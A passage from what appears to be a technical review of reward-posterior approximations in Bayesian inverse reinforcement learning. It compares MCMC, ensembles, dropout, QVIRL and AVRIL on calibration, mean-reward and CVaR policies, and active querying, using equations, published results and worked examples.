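| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 961 | 1,165 | 388 |

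(The appendix swaps the labels of the two MCMC columns. The labels here follow the paper's main results, which fit its other tables.)

MCMC with the mean reward was the most consistent, but we can learn little about uncertainty from the scores, because a policy trained on the mean reward can do well or badly whatever the spread around that mean.

A second test did use the spread. For several fixed policies, Brown and colleagues calculated the 5th percentile of the predicted return as a cautious estimate of each policy's quality. The policies included a weak player and one that does nothing. Doing nothing scores zero, but in some games it keeps the game going for a very long time, which can lead a learned reward function to predict a high return.

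| 5th percentile: weak player, doing nothing | MCMC | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 8, −1,557 | −120, −5,644 | −2, −3,386 |
| Breakout | 0.5, 1.0 | −506, −95,987 | 5, 3,912 |
| Enduro | 48, −32 | −138, −3,876 | 398, 850 |
| Seaquest | 11, 842 | −321, −28,210 | 50, 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | 21, 4 | −137, −312 | 0.8, −9 |

The ensemble ranked doing nothing below the weak player in all five games, while MCMC did so in three and dropout in two. In Seaquest, MCMC gave the right order only after Brown and colleagues added a ranked demonstration of doing nothing. They still consider the ensemble's bounds less informative than MCMC's, because the ensemble also ranked good policies low. In Beam Rider, for example, its bound for the best of four partly trained players was −304, below the weak player's −120, although the better player scored nearly six times as many points.

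The ensemble's bounds also mix uncertainty about the reward with variation between runs of the game. Brown and colleagues subtracted each network's average prediction for the weak player, so this player's average is 0 under all five networks. That player's bound of −120 in Beam Rider can therefore come only from variation between runs. The MCMC bounds average over runs first, so they reflect only uncertainty about the reward.

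The three methods also didn't approximate the same posterior. The MCMC version used frozen features that Brown and colleagues had trained on several extra tasks, such as predicting the next moment of the game. All layers of the ensemble members were trained on short, randomly chosen snippets, and the dropout network was trained on full demonstrations without the extra tasks. A bad result for dropout in Breakout could be due to its features as easily as to its uncertainty estimates. The comparison can help someone choose between complete systems, but it doesn't measure how closely an ensemble or dropout matches MCMC.

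### Calibration of neural reward models

More recent studies check calibration, which means checking whether preferences predicted with 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. Zhou and Biyik compared an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC with their own method, PreferenceEKF, which tracks a Gaussian distribution over 200 combinations of the network's weights and updates it after each answer. On one simulated walking task, with three random seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error. On the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, it came second to an ensemble that chose its own questions.

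Calibrated predictions are weak evidence for Zhou and Biyik's claim of a better posterior approximation, because even a single fitted network with no uncertainty about its rewards can be well calibrated on average. The result also doesn't show which method was closest to the MCMC samples, although such samples were available. The width of PreferenceEKF's posterior depends on three noise settings, and Zhou and Biyik found the method's performance sensitive to all of them.

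Sample size doesn't explain PreferenceEKF's advantage. In the main experiments, the ensemble had five members while the other methods used 100 samples. When Zhou and Biyik limited every method to five, PreferenceEKF still predicted preferences best.

*RewardUQ* ran a larger comparison on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It covered two kinds of ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation with a linear output layer. No method was best throughout, and the starting model mattered more than the method. In the two models examined in detail, all methods had similar calibration, with average errors below 0.1 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for their upper and lower bounds.

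The low error for the bounds is weak evidence of good calibration. The measure penalises an upper bound only when it is below the observed frequency, so bounds that are far too wide get a perfect score. The bounds are also wide by construction, since they combine the highest plausible reward for one answer with the lowest for the other. In the two-action example, adding one standard deviation for each reward gives 1.67 for the difference, whereas the exact standard deviation of the difference is 0.88. An ensemble could therefore be too narrow for each reward and still get a low error. The selection of settings also excluded those with large calibration errors on validation data, which favoured a low error.

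Poor calibration may come partly from the training data rather than the approximation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that standard preference training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which makes calibration worse. It recommends training on the annotators' degrees of confidence instead. This would change the exact posterior, so the approximation would still need to be checked.

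### The missing experiment

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with several baselines, including an ensemble version of IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values. They wanted to see whether ensembling alone provides similar benefits. But their table comparing posterior quality against MCMC on the 100 boards doesn't include the ensemble.

The test would be fairly easy to run on those same boards:

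1. Generate the boards and demonstrations as before, but choose all terminal squares at random, so that the prior matches the true rewards.
2. Run ValueWalk twice on each board, to measure the sampling noise.
3. Fit plain and perturbed ensembles with 5, 20 and 100 members, dropout at several rates, and a Laplace approximation, all with the same prior and the same model of the expert.
4. Compare each with the MCMC samples and with the prior alone, separately for visited and unvisited squares.

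The fits in step 3 don't require planning, because one can search over Q-values and convert them to rewards, as in ValueWalk. The search has to leave out the determinant, since the goal is the peak of the density over rewards. At the speeds Bajgar and colleagues measured for ValueWalk, an MCMC run with a thousand effective samples on a 64-square board should take about 12 minutes, and two runs on each of the 100 boards should take less than two days on one machine.

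A second test could reuse the frozen Atari features and apply the ensemble, dropout and Laplace approximations to the same 64 weights, 66 preferences and Gaussian prior. MCMC takes only minutes on this problem. The posterior has a single peak, so the members of a plain ensemble would all converge to the same point. It is harder to predict how well perturbed ensembles would do, or whether the Laplace approximation's errors on skewed posteriors would remain large when the same preferences inform dozens of weights.

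## When does a wrong posterior leave an ordinary agent's policy unchanged?

An agent that chooses the policy with the highest expected return and will learn nothing more about the reward needs only the posterior mean reward in each state. If an approximation gets those means right, the agent will act as it would under the exact posterior, even if the approximation's variances, correlations and tails are badly wrong. On the 100 random boards, QVIRL's means led to good policies, while AVRIL's led to policies that earned less than random moves.

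### Only the mean reward matters

The return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. For a policy $\pi$, let $d_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, where a visit after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$. These weights depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, and they add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The expected return under the posterior is then

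$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r(s)\Big]=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\mathbb{E}[r(s)]=J_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

where $\bar r$ is the posterior mean reward. So the agent can plan just once, for the mean reward, and get the policy with the highest expected return. This policy also has the lowest expected regret, because the other term in the regret, the return of the best policy for the true reward, doesn't depend on what the agent does. If each action has its own reward, the same argument works with visits to state-action pairs.

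Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007, but they state it more broadly than their proof allows. They claim that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected norm of the vector of losses from each starting state, whichever norm is used. The proof works for the sum of the losses, but not for, say, the largest loss.

Suppose an agent faces two separate decisions between actions $a$ and $b$, and two reward functions are equally likely. Under one, $a$ is better by 1.1 in the first decision and worse by 1 in the second. Under the other, $a$ is worse by 1 in the first and better by 1.1 in the second. On average $a$ is slightly better in both decisions, so the mean-reward policy picks it twice and always loses 1 in one of them. Picking $a$ and then $b$ loses nothing under the first reward function and at most 1.1 in either decision under the second, so its expected largest loss is 0.55, compared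 with 1 for the mean-reward policy.

In the two-action example, the variance differed widely between the approximations, but they all gave action 1 the higher mean reward, so this agent would pick action 1 under any of them.

### The mean can contradict the demonstrations

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the posterior mean averages over many rewards that don't fit the expert's behaviour, so the resulting policy may not fit that behaviour either. They recommend using the most probable reward instead.

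Their example is a chain of five states with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner knows the three middle rewards but not the two at the ends. Planning for the posterior mean gives a policy that stays at the left end, while planning for the most probable reward gives the expert's policy.

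Much of this comes from the prior. Choi and Kim centre it on the true rewards but restrict both unknown rewards to between 0 and 1, which shifts the prior means to 0.47 and 0.54. Moving right from the left end is optimal only if the left end's reward is below about 26% of the right end's. The demonstrations can't easily correct this, because under the true reward the better action at the left end has a Q-value only 0.11 higher.

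For this particular reward, an agent that starts at the left end and mistakenly stays there earns 1.0 instead of 2.14. This doesn't contradict the theorem, under which the policy is best on average over the posterior but not necessarily good for every reward the posterior allows.

Choi and Kim's gridworld results are harder to reconcile with the theorem, which implies that the posterior mean should give the smaller loss on average if the model is right and the sampler is accurate. They compared the mean with the most probable reward on four problems with the same Gaussian prior, from which they had drawn the true rewards. The most probable reward gave the smaller loss on all four, and the largest difference was 0.16 against 2.21.

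The posterior mean should also have the smallest expected squared error in the reward itself, yet the most probable reward was slightly closer to the truth in all four problems. This suggests that the computed means weren't the exact posterior means under a correct model. The expert acted optimally instead of making the Boltzmann errors that the model assumes, and the sampler may not have converged. The averages also cover only ten sets of demonstrations.

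### How much a wrong mean can cost

Let $m$ be the exact posterior mean reward and $\hat m$ the approximate one, and let $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ be the best policies for each. The expected return that the agent loses by following $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J_m(\pi)-J_m(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_s\big(d_{\hat\pi}(s)-d_\pi(s)\big)\big(\hat m(s)-m(s)\big).$$

To see why, write $m$ as $\hat m-(\hat m-m)$ on the left. The left side then equals the sum on the right plus $J_{\hat m}(\pi)-J_{\hat m}(\hat\pi)$, which can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat m$.

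If no mean reward is off by more than $e$, the sum is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, since each policy's weights add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $e=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent loses at most 2. It can lose that much. Suppose it must choose one of two squares to stay on forever, with exact mean rewards of 0.2 and 0. If the approximation puts both at 0.1, the agent may pick the square with reward 0 and lose 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2.

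Errors in values can do more damage than errors in rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound from Singh and Yee (1994) for an agent that looks one step ahead using inaccurate state values. If no value is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the agent loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.1 in every mean reward can shift the values by up to 1. The bound for $\varepsilon=1$ is 18, compared with 2 for an agent that plans fully with the wrong rewards. The reward bound is lower because full planning produces values that are consistent with each other, even when the rewards are wrong.

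### Why the cost is usually lower

The inequality above shows that errors in the mean cancel wherever both policies spend the same amount of time. Errors that take the form of potential shaping cancel completely. More generally, an error causes no loss unless it changes which action looks best.

The QVIRL paper gives an example on a small board with a single unknown reward. The agent can take a shortcut through the unknown square or walk around it, and $\gamma=0.8$. Bajgar and colleagues found that when the agent plans with the posterior mean, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. The agent would reach the unknown square one step later, so an error of $x$ in the square's mean reward changes the value of the shortcut by $0.8x$. The mean would have to be 3.5 too low before the agent changed its route.

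*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) analyses this effect for problems with two actions. The action gap in a state is the difference between the two optimal Q-values, and Q-value errors smaller than half the gap can't change which action the agent chooses. An error of $e$ in every mean reward shifts the Q-values by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, so the policy stays the same if every gap is larger than $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

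Even when some gaps are small, the loss shrinks faster than the error, because smaller errors reverse fewer choices and those choices matter less. Farahmand proves that if the probability of a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most proportional to $t^\zeta$, the loss is at most proportional to the largest Q-value error raised to the power $1+\zeta$. With $\zeta=1$, halving the error divides the bound by four. On a simulated chain of 500 states, the Q-value error fell roughly like $0.95^k$ after $k$ rounds of planning, while the loss fell like $0.95^{1.85k}$. At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its initial level and the loss to about 1%.

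However, a modest error can cause a large loss of return when the board has exits. Suppose every square has a mean reward of −1 and the agent stands next to an exit. Leaving gives a return of −1.9, and staying forever gives −10. If an approximation puts all the means at 0.1 instead, staying appears to return 1 and leaving only 0.19, so the agent stays and loses 8.1. On a board without exits, the same error would cause no loss, because it would add the same amount to the return of every policy.

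### Returns on the 100 boards

Bajgar and colleagues tested policies based on each method's posterior mean on the same 100 boards. They scaled the returns on each board so that random moves score 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. They also calculated each policy's expected return under the reference posterior on the same scale.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Expected return under the reference posterior |
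|---|---|---|
| Best for ValueWalk's mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 |
| Best for QVIRL's mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 |
| Best for AVRIL's mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 |
| Best for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 |

The theorem implies that no policy can beat ValueWalk's in the last column, apart from sampling noise. Even the best policy for the true reward scores much lower there, because it goes through squares that look unpromising from the demonstrations alone. QVIRL scores 5.7 points below ValueWalk, so its means are good enough for most decisions. AVRIL does no better than random moves.

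Scores in the last column can exceed 100 because the scale comes from the true reward. All three methods score about 28 to 37 points higher there than under the true reward, which is odd because, if the prior matched the boards, the true reward would be a typical draw from the exact posterior and the unscaled returns would be equal on average.

Some of the difference may come from the scaling, which gives extra weight to boards where even the best policy earns little more than random moves. The mismatched prior probably contributes too, because it allows ordinary squares to have rewards as high as those of the best exits, and the agent could stay on such a square and collect its reward repeatedly.

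### AVRIL's problem is its mean

This agent never uses the variance, so correcting AVRIL's variances would not change any of the agent's actions. AVRIL's low return must therefore come from errors in its mean rewards.

The Wasserstein distance couldn't have shown this. AVRIL's average distance from ValueWalk was 1.704, and a typical posterior standard deviation on these boards is about 2.75. A Gaussian approximation with the correct means but standard deviations 22% as large as the correct ones would be about as far from ValueWalk, and its mean-reward policy would earn the same as ValueWalk's.

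AVRIL's means are probably worse than the prior's. An agent that ignored the demonstrations would expect a reward of −1 on every square and walk to the nearest exit. About half of the exits are among the best 10% of squares, so this agent would probably beat random moves. AVRIL's bias towards the prior therefore can't fully explain a score of −22.2.

One possibility is the error described above, where the agent stays on a bad square because the square's estimated reward is slightly positive. The average square that isn't an exit has a true reward of about −1.6, so staying there forever gives a return of about −16, while an agent that moves at random soon reaches an exit. Bajgar and colleagues don't report where AVRIL's agents went, so this is a guess.

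The total variation between predicted policies was only slightly higher for AVRIL than for QVIRL, even though their returns differed greatly. This measure compares action probabilities, whereas the agent's choice depends only on which action is best for the mean reward. If two posteriors predict an action with probabilities of 51% and 49%, the distance is only 0.02, but the agent may choose differently. If they predict 95% and 60%, the distance is 0.35, but the agent may well choose the same action. The measure also gives every square equal weight, although a wrong choice on a square where the agent gets stuck lowers its return at every step.

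### Why AVRIL can still imitate well

AVRIL's usual policy comes directly from the Q-network, not from planning for its mean reward. The network only has to rank the actions correctly in familiar states to imitate the expert there.

AVRIL can imitate well, but it does not do so reliably. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations of each. In Space Invaders it scored 658, compared with 701 for QVIRL and 597 for behavioural cloning. In Pong it averaged −5.2 with a standard error of 9.7, while the other methods scored between 19 and 20.

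Chan and van der Schaar wanted the Q-network to reflect the expected reward, which is the right goal for an agent that will learn nothing more. Such an agent would lose nothing by using a single Q-function if the network contained the optimal Q-values for the exact posterior mean reward. And if AVRIL's two networks agreed on every square, planning for its mean reward would reproduce the Q-network's policy. Bajgar and colleagues don't report the Q-network's return on the 100 boards, so it is unclear whether its policy also performs badly there or the problem arises in the reward network.

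Chan and van der Schaar retrained a policy on AVRIL's learned reward for the intensive-care data, and it did almost as well as the Q-network, but they tested it on held-out records of similar patients. On the boards, the agent starts from a random square and has to plan across many squares that the expert never visited. If the mean reward for any of those squares is much too high, the agent will tend to plan a route there.

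### Agents that need more than the mean

The theorem assumes that the agent plans for the mean reward. Some agents instead average the optimal Q-values over the posterior. Choi and Kim prove that optimal Q-values are convex functions of the reward, so this average is never lower than the optimal Q-value for the mean reward, and it is often higher.

Suppose an agent can take a known reward of 0.4 or walk to a fork and collect either $r_A$ or $r_B$. The posteriors for $r_A$ and $r_B$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there is no discounting. An agent that plans for the mean reward values the fork at 0, so it takes the 0.4. An agent that averages Q-values over the posterior values the fork at 0.56, the expected value of the larger reward, so it walks to the fork. When it arrives, it still doesn't know which reward is larger, so it earns 0 on average.

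The width of the posterior affects this second agent's choice. If an approximation halves both standard deviations, the average falls to 0.28 and the agent switches to the 0.4. The overconfident posterior here leads to a better decision than the exact one.

In their control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues used an agent that picks the action with the highest median Q-value over ValueWalk's samples. The median value of the fork is 0.55, so this agent would also choose it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that errors in the spread are harmless for such an agent.

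Averaging the Q-values can be right if the agent will learn more before it has to choose. Suppose a sign at the fork shows which reward is larger. Walking there is then worth 0.56, and an agent that plans only for the current mean reward misses the opportunity. The spread of the posterior matters here even to an agent that only maximises expected return.

The same is true of an agent that can ask for more demonstrations. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues developed a method that picks the starting state where a demonstration should reveal most about the regret of the agent's current policy. The goal is a policy whose regret is below a chosen limit with high probability. Two posteriors with the same means give the same current policy but can lead to different requests. Under a posterior that has collapsed to a point, no demonstration appears informative, even when the exact posterior is still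 wide.

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the visit weights $d_\pi(s)$ are too. The expected return averages the product of weights and rewards, so it depends on how they vary together. Demonstrations can make them correlated, since an expert may avoid a route either because it is unpleasant or because it rarely leads to the goal. The mean reward is then not enough to determine the best policy, even for an agent that maximises expected return and will learn nothing more.

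## Which decisions depend on getting the spread right?

An agent needs the spread of the reward posterior as well as its mean if it has to avoid bad outcomes, choose what to ask the expert next, or show that its policy is good enough to use. In published tests, QVIRL's posterior was nearly as useful as the MCMC reference for choosing questions, but clearly less useful for cautious policies. AVRIL's was poor for both. The papers that introduced the two methods don't test whether their posteriors give reliable guarantees about a policy. Such a test would matter because a short calculation shows that a stated 1% risk of failure can really be 12% if the posterior is half as wide as it should be.

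### Caution along a path

For a Gaussian return, the 10% CVaR is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. A policy's return weights the reward of each square by $d_\pi(s)$, the discounted number of visits, so its variance under the posterior is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]=\sum_s\sum_{s'}d_\pi(s)\,d_\pi(s')\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(s),r(s')\big).$$

Unlike the mean, this variance depends on how the rewards along the path vary together. Suppose a policy visits five uncertain squares once each, with no discounting, and the exact posterior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each reward. The last column uses the best mean-field approximation.

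| Correlation between any two squares | Standard deviation of the return | Exact 10% CVaR | Mean-field 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.87 | −6.80 | −3.04 |
| 0 | 2.24 | −3.92 | −3.92 |
| −0.2 | 1.00 | −1.76 | −3.04 |

Mean-field inference reduces each variance to 0.6 both when the correlation is 0.5 and when it is −0.2. It therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in total reward for the path with positive correlations and overstates it for the path with negative correlations. Positive correlations arise when demonstrations show how squares compare but not how good they are overall. Negative correlations arise when an expert's choice of route shows that the route's total reward is high but not which squares are responsible.

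A common shortcut is to subtract a multiple of each square's standard deviation from its mean reward and then plan as usual. This treats the rewards as perfectly correlated. For five squares with independent rewards, it gives −8.8 instead of −3.9.

### A shortcut through an unknown square

The subtraction is accurate when only one reward is uncertain, which is nearly the case on the small board described earlier. At the posterior mean, the shortcut through an unknown square is worth 8.0 and the detour about 5.2. The prior for that square's reward has mean −1 and standard deviation 10, and the learner sees one demonstration, which is consistent with either route being best. When Bajgar and colleagues subtracted two posterior standard deviations, the value of the shortcut fell to 2.7 and the agent took the detour.

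Two standard deviations are therefore worth 5.3. If an approximation has the right mean but only $k$ times the right standard deviation, the cautious agent values the shortcut at $8.0-5.3k$. When $k$ is below about 0.53, this value exceeds 5.2 and the agent crosses the unknown square. The 90% intervals of an unbiased Gaussian posterior that narrow would contain the true reward 62% of the time. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained it only 52% of the time on the 100 boards, so errors of that size are realistic. QVIRL's posterior for the unknown square fits the MCMC samples well.

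The less cautious the agent, the smaller the error needed to change its route. An agent that subtracts 1.755 standard deviations switches to the shortcut at $k=0.60$, and one that subtracts 1.2 switches at $k=0.88$. For an agent that subtracts one standard deviation, the shortcut is the right choice by a margin of just 0.15, so a posterior 6% too wide would send it on the detour.

### Cautious policies on the 100 boards

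For each method, Bajgar and colleagues also computed a policy that maximises the 10% CVaR under that method's posterior. They then evaluated these policies under ValueWalk's posterior, on the same scale as the mean-reward policies.

| Method | CVaR of its mean-reward policy | CVaR of its cautious policy | Expected return: mean-reward policy, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 59.9 | 62.1 | 112.1, 107.7 |
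| QVIRL | 49.0 | 49.7 | 106.4, 89.6 |
| AVRIL | −86.3 | 14.0 | 5.4, 27.1 |

Even with the reference posterior, planning for CVaR improved CVaR by only 2.2 points, about the size of the standard errors. The mean-reward policy is probably already cautious on these boards, because the prior mean of −1 makes squares without evidence look slightly bad. By contrast, the best policy for the true reward has a CVaR of −4.1.

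QVIRL's cautious policy lowered expected return by 16.8 points and raised CVaR by 0.7 points, while ValueWalk's lowered expected return by 4.4 and raised CVaR by 2.2. So QVIRL's policy lost most of that return avoiding outcomes that aren't the worst ones under the reference posterior. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL's tails are less accurate than its mean.

This problem doesn't show up in QVIRL's coverage of 90.1%. Coverage is measured for each square separately and doesn't account for how far outside the interval a reward lies, but the CVaR of a return depends on the tails of many rewards combined. The Gaussian shape may be part of the problem, because exact reward posteriors often have a longer negative tail. Errors in the correlations could have the same effect, and the published results don't separate the two.

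AVRIL's cautious policy had a return of 36.7 under the true reward, compared with −22.2 for its mean-reward policy, although Bajgar and colleagues write that optimising CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods. Caution may have helped AVRIL by stopping the agent from staying forever on a bad square whose estimated reward is slightly positive. For example, if the estimated reward has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\gamma=0.9$, staying has an expected return of 1 but a CVaR of about −16.6. The exit can therefore look better even when the posterior is too narrow.

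### Fitting the approximation to the decision

If no approximation is accurate everywhere, it could at least be accurate where the decision depends on it. In 2011, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, proposed measuring an approximation $q$ by the loss it causes:

$$d_L(p\Vert q)=R_p(h_q)-R_p(h_p).$$

Here $h_q$ is the best action under $q$, $h_p$ is the best action under the exact posterior $p$, and $R_p$ is the expected loss under $p$. The measure $d_L$ is zero whenever the two actions are equally good under $p$, however much $q$ and $p$ differ. If the task is to report the posterior and the loss is the negative log density, $d_L$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$.

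Their example is a nuclear plant with an uncertain temperature. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical temperature. The Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL misses the small peak, and even the one with the lowest forward KL underestimates the danger. Suppose the large peak has 90% of the probability, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The small peak has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the critical temperature is 5. The chance of overheating is 5% under the exact posterior, 0.6% under the forward KL fit, and practically zero under the reverse KL fit. If a meltdown costs 100 times as much as a shutdown, the operator should shut the plant down at any risk above 1%, but would keep it running if they relied on either fit.

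Whether the posterior's spread matters depends on the loss function. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show that for predictions with squared error, the best action depends only on the posterior mean, much like the choice of an agent that maximises expected return. For a yes-or-no prediction where one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the best action depends on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, as it does for a cautious agent.

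One method alternates between choosing the best action and refitting the approximation with extra weight on the losses from that action. On synthetic classification problems where some errors carry larger losses than others, it sometimes improved slightly on a Laplace approximation. In one example, it reduced the excess loss from 0.0099 to 0.0084, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Expectation propagation, a general method that ignores these losses, reached 0.0011. In this example, a better general approximation therefore helped far more than adapting a poor one to the decision.

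The adaptation can also come after fitting. In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) correct a model's predictions to favour high-utility decisions, whichever approximate method produced them. Both papers concern prediction, but the same idea could be applied to inverse reinforcement learning, for example by choosing AVRIL's $\lambda$ based on the CVaR of the resulting policy. That would require reference samples, and the chosen value might be wrong for a different decision.

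### What makes a question worth asking

To choose a good question, an agent has to know how the expert's possible answers depend on the unknown reward. As noted earlier, an agent may predict two actions at 50% each because it is sure they are equally good, or because it is sure one is much better but doesn't know which. Another demonstration would teach it nothing in the first case, but would nearly settle which action is better in the second. Only predictions for several choices together distinguish the two cases. Five choices in a row would all be the same only 6% of the time in the first case, but nearly always in the second.

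*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that such joint predictions matter even for simple decisions. In its example, a service recommends two of four films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The first film will almost certainly please one type and not the other, and the second film does the reverse. The third and fourth each have a 62% chance of pleasing a user whose type is unknown. If the service picks the two films with the best individual chances, the user dislikes both about 13% of the time. If it picks the first two, the user almost certainly likes one.

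They also prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for good decisions. If the reward depends only on the predicted outcomes and lies between 0 and 1, an agent loses at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in expectation, where KL is the divergence from the exact joint prediction to the approximate one. For example, a divergence of 0.005 means an expected loss of at most 0.1. The total variation reported for the 100 boards compares predictions for single choices, so it doesn't give this bound for longer demonstrations.

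Requesting demonstrations in the states where the expert's action is hardest to predict can fail completely, even with a good posterior. Kweon and two co-authors proposed a method that does this in 2023, and Bajgar and colleagues tested it in 2025 on a board with a "jail" square that the agent can't leave. Every action in the jail has the same effect, so the expert chooses completely at random, and the method selected the jail every time. Two methods based on information gain found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

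The expected information gain of a demonstration from state $s_0$ is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{r|D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau|r,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau|r,s_0)-\log p(\tau|s_0,D)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the demonstration that the expert would give. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a direct way to estimate it:

1. Draw a set of reward functions from the posterior.
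2. For each one, simulate demonstrations from $s_0$ by an expert with that reward.
3. Compute the probability of each simulated demonstration under its own reward function, and its average probability under all the sampled reward functions.
4. Average the log of the ratio between these two probabilities.

For a single choice between two actions, the information gain is at most $\log 2\approx0.69$, and it is zero if every sampled reward function predicts the same action probabilities. If the difference between the two Q-values has posterior mean zero and a small variance $v$, the gain is about $\beta^2v/8$. Halving every standard deviation then divides every gain by about four but leaves the order of the questions unchanged, so uniform overconfidence does little harm when ranking such questions. It matters more whether the approximate posterior is wide where the exact posterior is wide, and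 whether it narrows after an answer.

In the two-action example, where the expert has picked action 1 three times, the expected gain from a fourth choice is 0.08 under the exact posterior and 0.13 under the mean-field approximation, which overstates the uncertainty in the reward difference. The error is larger for AVRIL with $\lambda=0.5$. After a million choices, 88% of them for action 1, the expected gain from one more is practically zero under the exact posterior but still above 0.2 under AVRIL's, so an agent that relied on AVRIL could keep asking the expert for choices that would teach it almost nothing.

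Another approach, ActiveVaR, which Daniel Brown and two co-authors introduced in 2018, requests demonstrations where the current policy might have high regret. It computes a high quantile of the regret from each starting state, such as the 95% quantile, and chooses the state where this value at risk is largest. This rule is very sensitive to the width of the posterior. If a Gaussian posterior gives an 8% chance that the alternative to the agent's chosen action is better, the 95% quantile of the regret is positive. Halving the posterior's width lowers the chance to 0.2% and the quantile to zero, so the agent has no reason to request a demonstration.

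ActiveVaR can choose a poor query even with the exact posterior. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues' 2025 paper, an agent first chooses between rewards of 2 and −2, and then between 10 and −10, without knowing which action gives which. ActiveVaR queries the first state because the possible regret there is largest, as it includes both choices. With $\gamma=0.9$ and equal chances of starting in either state, learning which action is better at the first state reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while learning this at the second would reduce it to 1. ActiveVaR still performed well in most of the paper's tests.

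### Thirty questions to the expert

In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared the posteriors from QVIRL, ValueWalk and AVRIL on random boards. Each learner started with one demonstration and could request up to 30 more of at most five steps each, using information gain about the reward to choose its requests. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about 10 requests.

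They conclude that AVRIL's uncertainty changes too little with new data to support good questions. This agrees with the variance formula, which doesn't include the number of demonstrations. It also agrees with the group's 2025 judgment, given without figures, that AVRIL was unreliable for active learning.

The comparison doesn't show how much of AVRIL's failure comes from requesting poorly chosen demonstrations, because AVRIL also had to learn from the demonstrations it received. One could separate these causes by having AVRIL and ValueWalk each learn from the demonstrations the other requested.

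Bajgar and colleagues had no MCMC reference for Lunar Lander. They used QVIRL to choose among 100 candidate starting states and compared its choices with random ones over 10 runs. QVIRL's choices were substantially better with both information gain and ActiveVaR. This suggests that its uncertainty estimates are useful on a larger problem, but doesn't show that they are correct.

### How overconfidence stops an agent from learning

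A similar problem is better understood for Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts while it is still learning. In each round, the agent draws one sample from its posterior, takes the best action under that sample, and updates the posterior with the reward it receives. The agent observes rewards instead of demonstrations, but it too decides which data it gets.

In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) simulated a choice between two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The prior means are 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent starts out favouring the worse option. With the prior standard deviation of 0.5, the exact method has a 13% chance of trying the better option in the first round. An approximation with a standard deviation 0.3 times as large has a chance of about 0.008%. Even once the agent knows that the worse option pays only 0.5, it tries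 the better one in just 0.4% of rounds with the narrow approximation, compared with 21% with the exact method. Over 100 rounds, both the narrow approximation and one that was 4.5 times too wide had higher regret than the exact posterior.

A small divergence from the exact posterior doesn't rule out this failure. Suppose the exact posterior gives the better option a 10% chance of being best, and an approximation gives it no chance. The approximation's reverse KL can be as low as $-\ln 0.9\approx0.11$, yet the agent never tries the better option. If the other option's rewards carry no information about which is better, the exact posterior stays at 10% and the agent loses the same amount in every round.

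Phan and colleagues prove that occasional random choices, made for example with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, solve this problem for errors bounded in the reverse KL. The exact posterior then concentrates on the best option, and so must any approximation whose reverse KL stays below a fixed bound. In simulations with 50 options, random choices reduced the regret of both mean-field inference and a five-member ensemble. They didn't help the approximation that was too wide in the two-option problem, because it already explored enough.

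They also tested the exact method and the narrow approximations on data collected by the other, which would be a useful test for AVRIL. When the exact method chose the actions and the approximations only used the resulting data, their regret fell substantially. When the approximations chose the actions, regret stayed about as high even with exact sampling from the resulting posterior. The approximations therefore raised regret mainly by choosing actions that failed to collect the needed data.

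In reward learning, the equivalent of a random choice is occasionally requesting a demonstration from a random state. The theorem wouldn't guarantee that this helps AVRIL, because AVRIL's reverse KL to the exact posterior can grow without limit as demonstrations accumulate.

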